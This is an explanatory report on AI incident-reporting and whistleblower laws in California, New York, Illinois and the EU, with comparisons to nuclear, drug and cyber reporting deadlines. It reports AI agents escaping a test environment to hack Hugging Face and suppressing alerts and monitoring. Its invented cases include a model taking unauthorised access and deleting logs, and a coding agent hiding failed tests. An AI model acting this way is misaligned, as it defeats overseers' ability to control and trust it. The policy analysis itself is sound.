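# Reporting AI Safety Incidents: Deadlines for Companies, Protection and Awards for Whistleblowers

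## Why would an AI regulator need both incident reports and whistleblowers?

An AI incident report notifies a public authority that an AI system has caused harm or nearly caused it. The law usually requires the company that built or runs the system to send the report. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to a superior, an authority or the public. Governments have long used both incident reports and whistleblowers to learn about dangers in aviation, nuclear power, finance and health care. In the last few years they have started using them for AI, especially for the few companies that train the most powerful models.

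### The information gap

A company that trains an AI model usually sees the model's failures before anyone else does, often before the model is on sale, because it runs the tests, keeps the logs and employs the people who can read them. A regulator has none of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, observed that most of the available information about developers' practices comes from what developers choose to disclose. It drew on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 large developers on how much they publish. The average score was 31% for the steps developers take against risks and 15% for the effects of their models in use. Those scores are two years old and don't measure whether the disclosures are truthful, but outsiders clearly had little information.

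In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over a July incident in which its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta also says nobody outside the company knows the true extent of the problem because OpenAI has not been open about it, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified.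 No court has ruled on these claims. The state's count of these losses of control comes from OpenAI itself, and the state has no independent count to check it against.

An authority can demand documents, but a subpoena helps only once the authority knows there is something to ask about. When Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in October, the Hugging Face attack had been public since July. Bonta still accuses the company of stonewalling, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). Sometimes a victim also sees the failure. Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion into its data-processing systems, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A failure that stays inside the company's own network has no outside victim to complain.

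### How each channel fails

A reporting duty works only if someone at the company notices the event, recognises that the law covers it, and admits it to an authority that may then punish the company.

Companies can find it hard to notice the incidents they are supposed to report. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaping agents in the run-up to the July attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The difference matters because a company that missed the signs had nothing to report. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Bommasani and colleagues had argued a year earlier that reports are only as good as the reporter's means of detecting the event. OpenAI seems to agree, since in August 2026 it asked California to amend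 its AI safety law to require monitoring during training and testing, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Someone has to judge whether an event counts as a reportable incident, and that person usually works for the company. Many AI failures are near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and whether a near miss meets a legal definition is often debatable.

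A legal duty to report may not be enough to make companies admit incidents. Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting elsewhere, such as of adverse reactions to vaccines. They expect reporting to work better for risks that companies and regulators both want to fix, or where the law offers a safe harbor, which promises lenience to those who report. If an AI agent escapes a month before a product launch, the company seems unlikely to share the regulator's interest in fixing the problem.

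A whistleblower can get around all of this because he or she doesn't need anyone's permission at the company. But whistleblowing depends on what one person knows and is willing to risk. An engineer may see only one team's logs, or may misread them. Whistleblowers also risk retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion. Laws forbid retaliation only for a protected disclosure, which is a report whose content, recipient and maker all meet the law's conditions. The content condition can be hard to meet in AI cases. Bommasani and colleagues note that many existing protections cover reports of lawbreaking, while a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law. Some laws in other fields also create award schemes, which pay whistleblowers a share of the money the government collects.

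Regular reports in a common format also let an authority count events, compare companies and spot a weakness that several models share. An authority cannot calculate incident rates from tips, because they arrive only when someone is troubled or frustrated enough to come forward.

Incident reports and whistleblowers can each give a regulator information that the other fails to provide, as an invented case shows. An AI agent under test gets out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and copies files from a hospital supplier. The company's incident team finds the traffic in the logs, but the head of the team calls it a test fault, below the legal threshold for reporting, and sends no report. An engineer who has read the same logs disagrees and tells the attorney general, who now knows what to ask the company for. If the engineer instead keeps quiet because their visa depends on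 the job, the attorney general has to rely on the company's duty to report. The head of the team must make a decision by a deadline, knows that investigators may one day read it, and on reflection files the report. Neither channel would alert the attorney general if nobody had looked at the logs.

Incident reporting and whistleblowing probably also strengthen each other. A manager who wants to hide an incident has to consider that any colleague who saw it might report it, and an engineer can make a more precise complaint when the law states what the company should have reported.

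Outside auditors could fill part of the gap and catch some problems that nobody inside has noticed. But Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Audits can test whether a company's reporting system works, but they are a poor substitute for hearing about an event the week it happens.

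### The laws and their terms

Four laws matter most for what follows. Three are American state laws that share much of their vocabulary. The first was California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must report what the law calls critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), describes these rules. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

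New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally used a different test, based on how much a company had spent on computing. Lawmakers then agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains the switch to California's definition of the models in scope, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the identical revenue threshold. According to the National Law Review, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. IRMI notes that the office will take reports from the public as well as from developers. Illinois followed in 2026 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which KTVU describes as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

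The EU AI Act is a much broader statute, and it calls its reportable event a "serious incident". Providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" must report these incidents, and so must providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

| Law | Developers in scope | Who receives incident reports | Dates |
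|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Cal OES | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the same models as in California, with the same revenue line for large ones | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Signed 19 December 2025, amended in 2026; duties begin 1 January 2027 |
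| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, in a framework similar to California's | State authorities | Signed July 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; providers of high-risk systems | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities for general-purpose models; national market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems | General-purpose models: duties since 2 August 2025. High-risk systems: later |

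The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Keith (2026) noted in early December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, but Congress may soon add to or override state laws. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since proposed a rewrite that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees interest in federal AI legislation in both parties but calls its scope and timing uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

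### From a veto to SB 53

California's law grew out of SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that the state legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build in a way to shut their models down, and it would have made their liability for harm clearer, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Critics feared that it would stifle innovation and crush open-source AI. Newsom called it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*.

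Newsom then asked three academic and policy leaders for an alternative: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had prominently opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their working group published the California Report in June 2025, which endorsed no particular bill. Its motto was "trust but verify", meaning that developers, who know the technology best, should explain how they manage its risks, and others should have the means to check.

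Adverse-event reporting (the report's term for incident reporting) was one of those means. The working group liked it because a regulator can learn of a harm without having listed it in advance, and because a company has to report only when something goes wrong. It advised the state to start with a small, tightly defined set of harms, review the reports often and widen the criteria as it learned, since overly broad criteria elsewhere had made useful reports hard to find. It also wanted reports to go to agencies with the relevant expertise. Agencies would have to pay people to read them. The working group cited an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency's own mandatory reporting scheme would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though it thought the benefits were likely to be far larger. Its 2025 advice now looks limited because it had in mind mostly harm from models already in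 use, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out during testing.

On whistleblowers, the report mostly laid out choices, such as whether to protect contractors and whether to cover dangers that break no law, so long as the person reports in good faith. It leaned towards covering a wider range of topics and wanted clear reporting channels, but deliberately left aside enforcement and non-disclosure agreements. The AI Whistleblower Initiative welcomed the good-faith standard but complained that the rest fell short of international standards that already bind most AI companies in other countries. "A Right to Warn", a 2024 open letter by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, had called for both whistleblower protection and an adverse-event reporting system, as CalMatters noted when the working group's draft came out.

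Wiener also wrote SB 53, which was meant to put the report's advice into law. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) present it as an answer to a dilemma over evidence. A state may lock in bad rules if it regulates early but leave people exposed if it waits, so the law begins by making companies produce information. Incident reports go to Cal OES, while whistleblowers who turn to the state go to the Attorney General. Either office may pass reports on, and from January 2027 each must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary. The law goes further than the report, which focused on models in use, by requiring incident reports to state whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in such use, by default every three months.

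The Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch", and late amendments had made it lighter. They limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Each cut can be defended, and the working group had advised starting narrowly on incident reporting, but the cuts overlap. A contractor who sees an agent escape from a test without hurting anyone may find that the company has no duty to report it, that the bill doesn't protect contractors who speak up, and that no independent audit is required.

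After the break-ins of 2026, a press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026), announced recommendations to expand incident reporting and require continuing outside oversight. The proposals would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. Legislators could introduce bills to enact them from 7 December.

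## What counts as a serious AI incident?

An AI company has to report an event only if it meets the law's definition of an incident. A company plainly should report an AI-designed plague and not a chatbot's mistake about a train time, but the cases in between are harder to judge. California, New York and Illinois require companies to report very few of these cases. The EU requires them to report more, though it leaves out some events that the state laws include.

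The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sorts these events into incidents and hazards. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. This includes harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, certain other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. If a self-driving car runs a red light on an empty street, that is a hazard, which most people would call a near miss. It would be an incident if the car hit a cyclist. The OECD calls graver cases, including any death, "serious AI incidents". Its definitions are not legally binding, and were written so that governments could count the same things.

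### California's four categories

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident instead of using the OECD's terms. Three of the four require harm to have already happened.

One kind of incident involves a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The law covers theft of the weights and unauthorized access or changes to them, but only if death or bodily injury results.

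Loss of control of a frontier model also counts, again only where it causes death or bodily injury. The law doesn't define "loss of control". An agent that breaks out of a sealed test environment seems a clear case, but a model that stays where it should be and ignores an instruction to stop is a less clear one.

The law also covers harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materializes. Among other conditions, the risk must involve harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

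The remaining category, deception, is the only one that does not require harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The exception for evaluations may cover only deception that the test was designed to elicit. Suppose testers give a model a fake opportunity to switch off its monitoring to see whether it will. If it does, the developer has nothing to report, because the test was designed to elicit deception. But if a model switches off its monitoring during a test of its programming skills, the exception doesn't obviously apply. This difference matters in practice because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test environment.

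Requiring bodily injury has odd results. The injury can be slight, and one victim is enough, but property damage doesn't count under the categories for model weights and loss of control. A developer must report a runaway agent that makes a warehouse robot break a worker's wrist, but probably doesn't have to report one that destroys $900 million worth of data without hurting or deceiving anyone.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

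A catastrophic risk, under SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is lost or damaged. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
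- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore depends on what the model did as well as on how much harm followed. If engineers relied on a frontier model's faulty calculations and their bridge collapsed, killing 200 people, the collapse wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk coming true, because the model hadn't helped to make a weapon, attacked anything or escaped anyone's control. A billion-dollar hack may not count either if criminals directed the model closely throughout, because the cyberattack clause applies only where meaningful human oversight is absent. The words "single incident" also seem to rule out adding together deaths from separate incidents, so sixty deaths in sixty unrelated conversations with a chatbot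 wouldn't reach the threshold.

Several exclusions narrow the definition further. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), so a poison recipe that is also in a library book is excluded. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably includes most military use. Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count if the model didn't materially contribute to it. A fall in the value of shares is not damage to property, so a hack that cuts a company's market value by $5 billion doesn't meet the threshold on that ground alone.

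It is unclear whether the harm itself has to pass the threshold. Suppose terrorists use a frontier model's help to make a nerve agent and release it in a station, and 12 people die. On the more natural reading, the catastrophic risk hasn't come true, because fewer than 50 people were killed or badly hurt. But the foreseeable risk was that such an attack would kill hundreds, so one could argue that the risk did come true, with fewer deaths than feared. A cautious developer would report the attack, but one that wanted to avoid reporting it would have a reasonable argument.

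### What the amendments changed

The bill was considerably broader two months before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the July 2025 wording in its analysis.

| Category | July 2025 version | Final law | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorized access, change or theft | Only if death or bodily injury results | Yes |
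| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 people, or $1 billion | More than 50 people, or $1 billion | Yes |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property rights | Death or bodily injury only | Yes |
| Deception of the developer | Any use of deception to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test for it | The same, but only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

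In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that lawmakers had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The most important change was to the weights category. The July wording would have required developers to report a theft of model weights when they discovered it, but the final wording requires a report only if someone is hurt as a result.

Lawmakers widened the definition by halving the required number of victims from 100 to 50, but some less visible edits narrowed it. The July version applied to a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and the final law dropped "assist". The earlier text covered crimes committed with "limited human intervention", while the final law covers only those committed without meaningful human oversight. Harm could also build up over a "scheme, or course of conduct" in the July version, but must now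 come from a single incident. That version covered all of a large developer's foundation models, whereas the duty to report now applies only to those above the computing threshold. SB 53 merely encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

The same act contains a second, wider definition of "critical safety incident" in its whistleblower chapter, which includes the theft of weights if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to property. That chapter uses the term to identify which employees it protects, so the wider definition doesn't expand the company's duty to report, but it does show that the California Legislature had a middle option available.

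### The same words in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois use the same four categories almost word for word. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over the RAISE Act with a proposal that was nearly verbatim SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators then negotiated to restore some stronger provisions, but these did not include the definition of an incident. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text, has California's injury requirements, its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and all its exclusions, including the one for share values. New York's law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

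The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same four categories and threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act's exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and other software also match those of the other two states.

Because the three states use identical wording, developers can apply one test in all of them. But an event that falls outside one state's definition falls outside all three. New York's definition, for example, doesn't cover the theft of model weights that California decided to leave out.

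An Illinois House bill by Representative Daniel Didech took a different approach. As introduced, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have set up reporting of safety incidents involving chatbots as well as frontier models. This approach starts with the products people use, many of which may hurt someone even though they will never be involved in a billion-dollar disaster.

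### The EU's list of harms

The EU AI Act is closer to the OECD's approach. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
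- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death counts as a serious incident, whether the AI system was attacking someone, escaping or making a mistake. The bridge collapse that California's definition excludes would easily qualify here. This definition also has a category for fundamental rights, which the American laws discussed here lack. That category could cover recruitment software that unlawfully screens out women, even though nobody is physically injured.

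The word "indirectly" widens the definition a good deal. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, released for consultation in September 2025, the European Commission gave the example of software that misreads a medical image. A doctor relies on the result and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient is harmed. The Commission would treat this as a serious incident even though the doctor chose the treatment. That seems right, since most high-risk systems advise people who then make the decision. But the provider may then need to find out what the doctor did and why.

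Article 73 of the AI Act sets out the reporting duty for high-risk systems. To avoid duplicate reports, where a provider of certain high-risk systems already has an equivalent duty under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

Article 55 places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information about them along with possible corrective measures. This duty fits a little awkwardly with the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which covers an AI *system*, such as a finished medical app, rather than the *model* inside it. The model may come from another company, which may be the last to learn that a patient was harmed.

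The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, adds some detail. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to report when they know, or suspect with reasonable likelihood, that their model led to one of the listed harms. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, even if no one is injured. These include theft of the model's weights and cases where a model copies its own weights out. For signatories, the Code therefore covers the event that California's lawmakers removed.

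Under the Code, signatories include data on near misses that are part of a pattern connected to a serious incident, but they don't have to report every near miss.

The American laws and the EU's also differ over models that a company hasn't released. SB 53 applies to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so it covers a model that only the company's own staff use. A model still in training may not be covered, since the law defines a frontier model by the computing power already used to train it. The EU Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Signatories of the Code commit to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life, which appears to go further than the Act. A company contesting a request for information about an unreleased model might well point to that difference between the Code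 and the Act.

### How high should the bar be?

The argument for a high bar is partly about cost. The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that Cal OES's work under SB 53 might cost in the low millions of dollars a year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis for the full Assembly. That work includes more than incident reports, and the sum is small for California. But a broader definition would also mean more reports, and the California Report had already warned that useful ones get lost when the criteria are too broad. The July wording on deception could have had this effect. A coding agent that edits a log to hide a failed test has arguably deceived its developer and subverted its monitoring. If agents do this often and every case must be reported, useful reports will be hard to find among the rest.

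Companies also want to know in advance what they must report. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the "inherently subjective nature" of some terms in SB 53's whistleblower provisions, and noted that researchers may disagree about which actions constitute a risk at all. The objection applies at least as well to the deception category, where a company has to decide whether an episode shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk, with no baseline to measure the increase against. Establishing that a person has died takes much less judgement. A fixed list of harms is easier to follow and enforce, though it will miss harms its drafters didn't foresee.

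The definition of a serious incident also affects how much companies test. A company that tests its models thoroughly will find more failures than one that barely tests them. If companies must report every failure to the state, the careful company looks worse and has a reason to test less. The exception for evaluations solves part of this problem, and a high threshold for what counts as serious solves more of it, because most failures in testing hurt nobody.

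The argument for a low bar is that authorities should be warned before a disaster happens. The California Legislature said one purpose of incident reporting is for authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argued that governments need to hear of critical safety incidents so they can intervene before the incidents escalate into catastrophes. But three of the four categories apply only after someone has been hurt, so they provide late warning.

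Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to injury or death. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March and the developer discovers the theft in April. In November, criminals use the stolen copy to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft meets the definition only then, and only if the developer learns that the attackers used its model. The state has lost seven months in which it could have warned hospitals or helped to find the thieves. The developer might have called the FBI in April anyway, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

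Disasters that kill more than 50 people are rare, and with luck AI will cause none for years. A regulator that hears only about disasters will therefore have almost nothing to learn from. Near misses can reveal the same weaknesses without the deaths, which is partly why aviation authorities collect reports of them.

A legal duty to report may also help companies that want to be open. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported SB 53, it warned that without such a law developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A company that volunteers its near misses while its rivals keep quiet risks its reputation, and that risk is smaller if everyone has to report. Anthropic was writing about the whole bill and didn't ask for a lower threshold for reporting incidents, but the same reasoning applies to one.

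Whether the bar is too high depends on the category. For stolen weights, the injury requirement is hard to defend. Such thefts are presumably uncommon and easy to identify once detected, so a duty to report them would produce few reports, and nobody can recall the stolen copies. Loss of control is a closer call because the term is vague. Still, if the 80-odd losses of control in California's complaint against OpenAI are typical, reports seem unlikely to overwhelm regulators, since one official could read 80 short reports. The case for a filter is strongest for deception, since minor examples may be very common, but California's filter relies on the company's own judgement of catastrophic risk.

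Lawmakers could also require a full report when harm occurs but only a short notice, or a periodic count, for hazards. This would keep urgent reports few while still letting the state see how often things nearly go wrong.

### Four invented events

The following cases show how the definitions differ, assuming that the model exceeds both the American and the EU computing thresholds and that its developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

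*Stolen weights.* Hackers copy a model's weights from the developer's servers. Nobody is hurt, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy.

*A chatbot and a death.* A chatbot tells a user that two medicines are safe to take together. They aren't, and the user dies.

*A model hides its actions.* A developer's staff use an unreleased model to write software. The model gives itself access to systems it isn't supposed to use, then deletes the log entries that would have revealed this. An engineer finds out a week later.

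An AI agent that helps run an electricity grid makes a switching error that cuts power to a city for two days. The outage costs $300 million but injures nobody.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU | OECD term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | No: nobody has died or been injured | Yes under the Code, as a serious cybersecurity breach; doubtful under Article 3(49) alone | Hazard |
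| Chatbot and a death | Probably not: one death, and no clear loss of control | Yes, if the developer knows or reasonably suspects that the advice led to the death | Serious AI incident |
| Model that hides its actions | Perhaps: yes if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not, unless it amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach | Hazard |
| Power cut | No: no injury, and too little damage | Perhaps: the disruption was serious but may not be irreversible; the $300 million may count as serious harm to property | Incident |

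The chatbot case depends on what "loss of control" means. A lawyer for the victim's family might argue that the developer lost control of the model because it gave lethal advice against its instructions. The developer would reply that the chatbot was working as usual and gave a wrong answer. The developer is probably right, because otherwise every harmful mistake would count as a loss of control and the phrase would add nothing.

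The case of the hidden actions is the only one of the four in which the American laws may cover more than the EU's. The people who built the model would have to decide whether its actions had increased the risk, and the answer would depend largely on the purpose of those actions. If the model gave itself access to the system that enforces limits on its own behaviour, the developer would struggle to deny that the risk had increased. If it was trying to get a faster server to finish its task, and hid the evidence because it had learned that staff would object, honest engineers could disagree.

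In the American states, the power cut still wouldn't count if the only change were that it caused $2 billion in damage. That would pass the damage threshold, but a switching error doesn't involve a cyberattack, a weapon or an escape from control. The $2 billion cut would probably count if the agent had made the same switch while ignoring the operators' commands to stop. A far less costly cut would probably count too if one person had been hurt falling down a dark staircase and the developer accepted that either it or the grid's operators had lost control of the model.

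## How do other industries set reporting deadlines, and are they met?

Other industries have had reporting deadlines for decades. Their rules differ a lot, but nearly all specify the same five things: which fact starts the clock (the trigger), how long the company has to report, who receives the report, what it must contain, and what the company must send afterwards.

### The parts of a deadline

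American nuclear plants have some of the tightest deadlines. If a reactor's protection system shuts it down because of a dangerous pressure reading, the plant has four hours to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, according to the federal regulation *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (eCFR). The first notice can be short, since the plant mainly has to identify the kind of event. While the event lasts, the plant must immediately report any worsening of conditions, the results of its own assessments, and anything about the plant's behaviour that its staff don't understand. It must also keep a line open to the NRC if asked.

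The plant must also send the NRC a written report within 60 days of discovering the event. The eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires the report to be clear enough that a reader who knows reactors, but not that particular plant, can follow what happened. The report must explain what failed and why, how staff found out, which other systems could have done the same job, and what the plant will change. It must also list known similar events at the same plant and name someone the NRC can phone with questions. Requiring a short early notice and then fuller reports at later deadlines is called staged reporting.

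The table compares the nuclear rules with six others. Two are EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, and NIS2, a 2022 directive on network security in sectors such as energy, transport and banking. The last row describes the 2025 version of a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

| Field | Trigger | Length | Recipient | Content of the first report | Follow-up |
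|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants: urgent notice (10 CFR 50.72) | Declaring an emergency, or the occurrence of a listed event | 1, 4 or 8 hours | NRC | Type of event or emergency | Immediate updates while the event lasts |
| US nuclear plants: written report (10 CFR 50.73) | Discovery | 60 days | NRC | Full account, causes, safety consequences, planned changes | More detail if the NRC asks |
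| US drug trials | Finding that the information qualifies; for unexpected deaths and life-threatening reactions, first receipt of the information | 15 days; 7 days for the gravest cases | Food and Drug Administration (FDA); for 15-day reports, also the doctors running the trial | The suspected reaction and any similar earlier ones | Relevant new information |
| US medical devices | Becoming aware | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed or the FDA has asked | FDA | The device, the event and the patient | Supplemental reports |
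| Data breaches (GDPR) | Becoming aware | 72 hours, where feasible | National data protection authority | Nature of the breach, rough number of people affected, likely consequences, response | Further details in phases |
| EU network security (NIS2) | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | National cyber response team or authority | Whether the company suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries | Fuller notice at 72 hours; final report a month after that |
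| Cyber incidents at US-listed companies | The company's finding that the incident is material | 4 business days | The public, through a stock-market filing | Nature, scope, timing and impact | Amended filing with facts missing from the first |
| Automated-driving crashes in the US | Notice of the crash | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser ones | NHTSA | The vehicle, the place, injuries and a description | Updates when important facts change |

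### When the clock starts

When a deadline starts can sometimes give a company more time than the length of the deadline itself. American listed companies have four business days to disclose a material cyberattack, but the four days begin only when the company concludes that the attack is material, meaning roughly that it would matter to a reasonable investor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, requires companies to decide this "without unreasonable delay". A company that finds hackers in its network on 1 March and concludes on 31 March that the break-in is material can publish in the first week of April and still be on time, if it was reasonable to take a month to decide.

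A company running a drug trial must tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected suspected reaction within 15 days. The FDA's *IND application reporting safety reports* counts those days from when the company first receives the information. But *Beginner's Guide to IND Safety Reporting Under 21 CFR 312(c)*, by Advarra, a firm that provides services for clinical trials, counts them from when the company determines that the information qualifies for reporting. The regulation's wording supports Advarra. If an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, however, the company has seven days from when it first receives the information, so it can't extend the deadline by taking longer to decide.

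Makers of medical devices must report once they "become aware" of a reportable event. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 803*, a manufacturer is aware when any of its employees is, so the 30-day deadline can start running when a repair technician learns that an infusion pump failed, even if no one at head office knows. For the urgent five-day report on a danger to public health, the deadline depends on when a narrower group becomes aware, which includes people who supervise technical staff and people whose job is to collect reports of harm. What they learn by analysing trends also counts, which makes sense because a dangerous fault may become obvious only after dozens of small failures.

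A deadline that runs from when a company becomes aware of a problem gives it less reason to look for problems, and one that runs from a finding gives it a reason to delay the finding. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids much of this by counting its four- and eight-hour notice deadlines from when the event occurs, which is practical because a reactor's instruments record a shutdown as it happens. The same rule would be harsh for a hidden failure, because the report could be overdue before anyone could notice the problem. The NRC therefore counts the deadline for the written report from discovery, and plants must generally report events they discover up to three years after they occurred.

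### Why some companies get hours and others get weeks

A short deadline makes sense if someone outside the company can still do something useful with the news. The NRC wants immediate reports because it may have to act at once to protect the public and may need accurate information to respond to public concern. The second reason explains why the four-hour list includes any safety-related event for which the plant plans a news release. The sooner people learn of a data breach, the sooner they can change their passwords and cancel their cards. If a drug seems to have killed someone in a trial, doctors can stop giving it to the other participants. Nobody outside a nuclear plant urgently needs a full analysis of why a valve stuck, so the plant can take 60 days to produce it.

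The time it takes to establish the facts matters too. Operators know within seconds that a reactor has shut down. Doctors may need days to judge whether a patient died of the drug or the disease, and a company may need weeks to find out what hackers took. Regulators can still ask for an early report if it covers only what a company can know by then. NIS2's 24-hour warning mostly covers whether the company suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The initial assessment of the incident's severity can wait until the 72-hour notice.

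Finally, the people who know most about an emergency are usually the ones trying to end it, so reporting can take engineers away from work such as closing the security hole the hackers used. NIS2's preamble says that reporting shouldn't divert a company's resources from handling the incident. Staged reporting helps here as well, since a short notice takes a few minutes and staff can write the long report once the emergency is over.

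The NRC developed its present system gradually. In February 1980, less than a year after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, it began requiring plants to report 12 types of significant event within an hour. It later dropped some categories, separated emergencies from other events, and gave plants one, four or eight hours to report the non-emergencies, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*.

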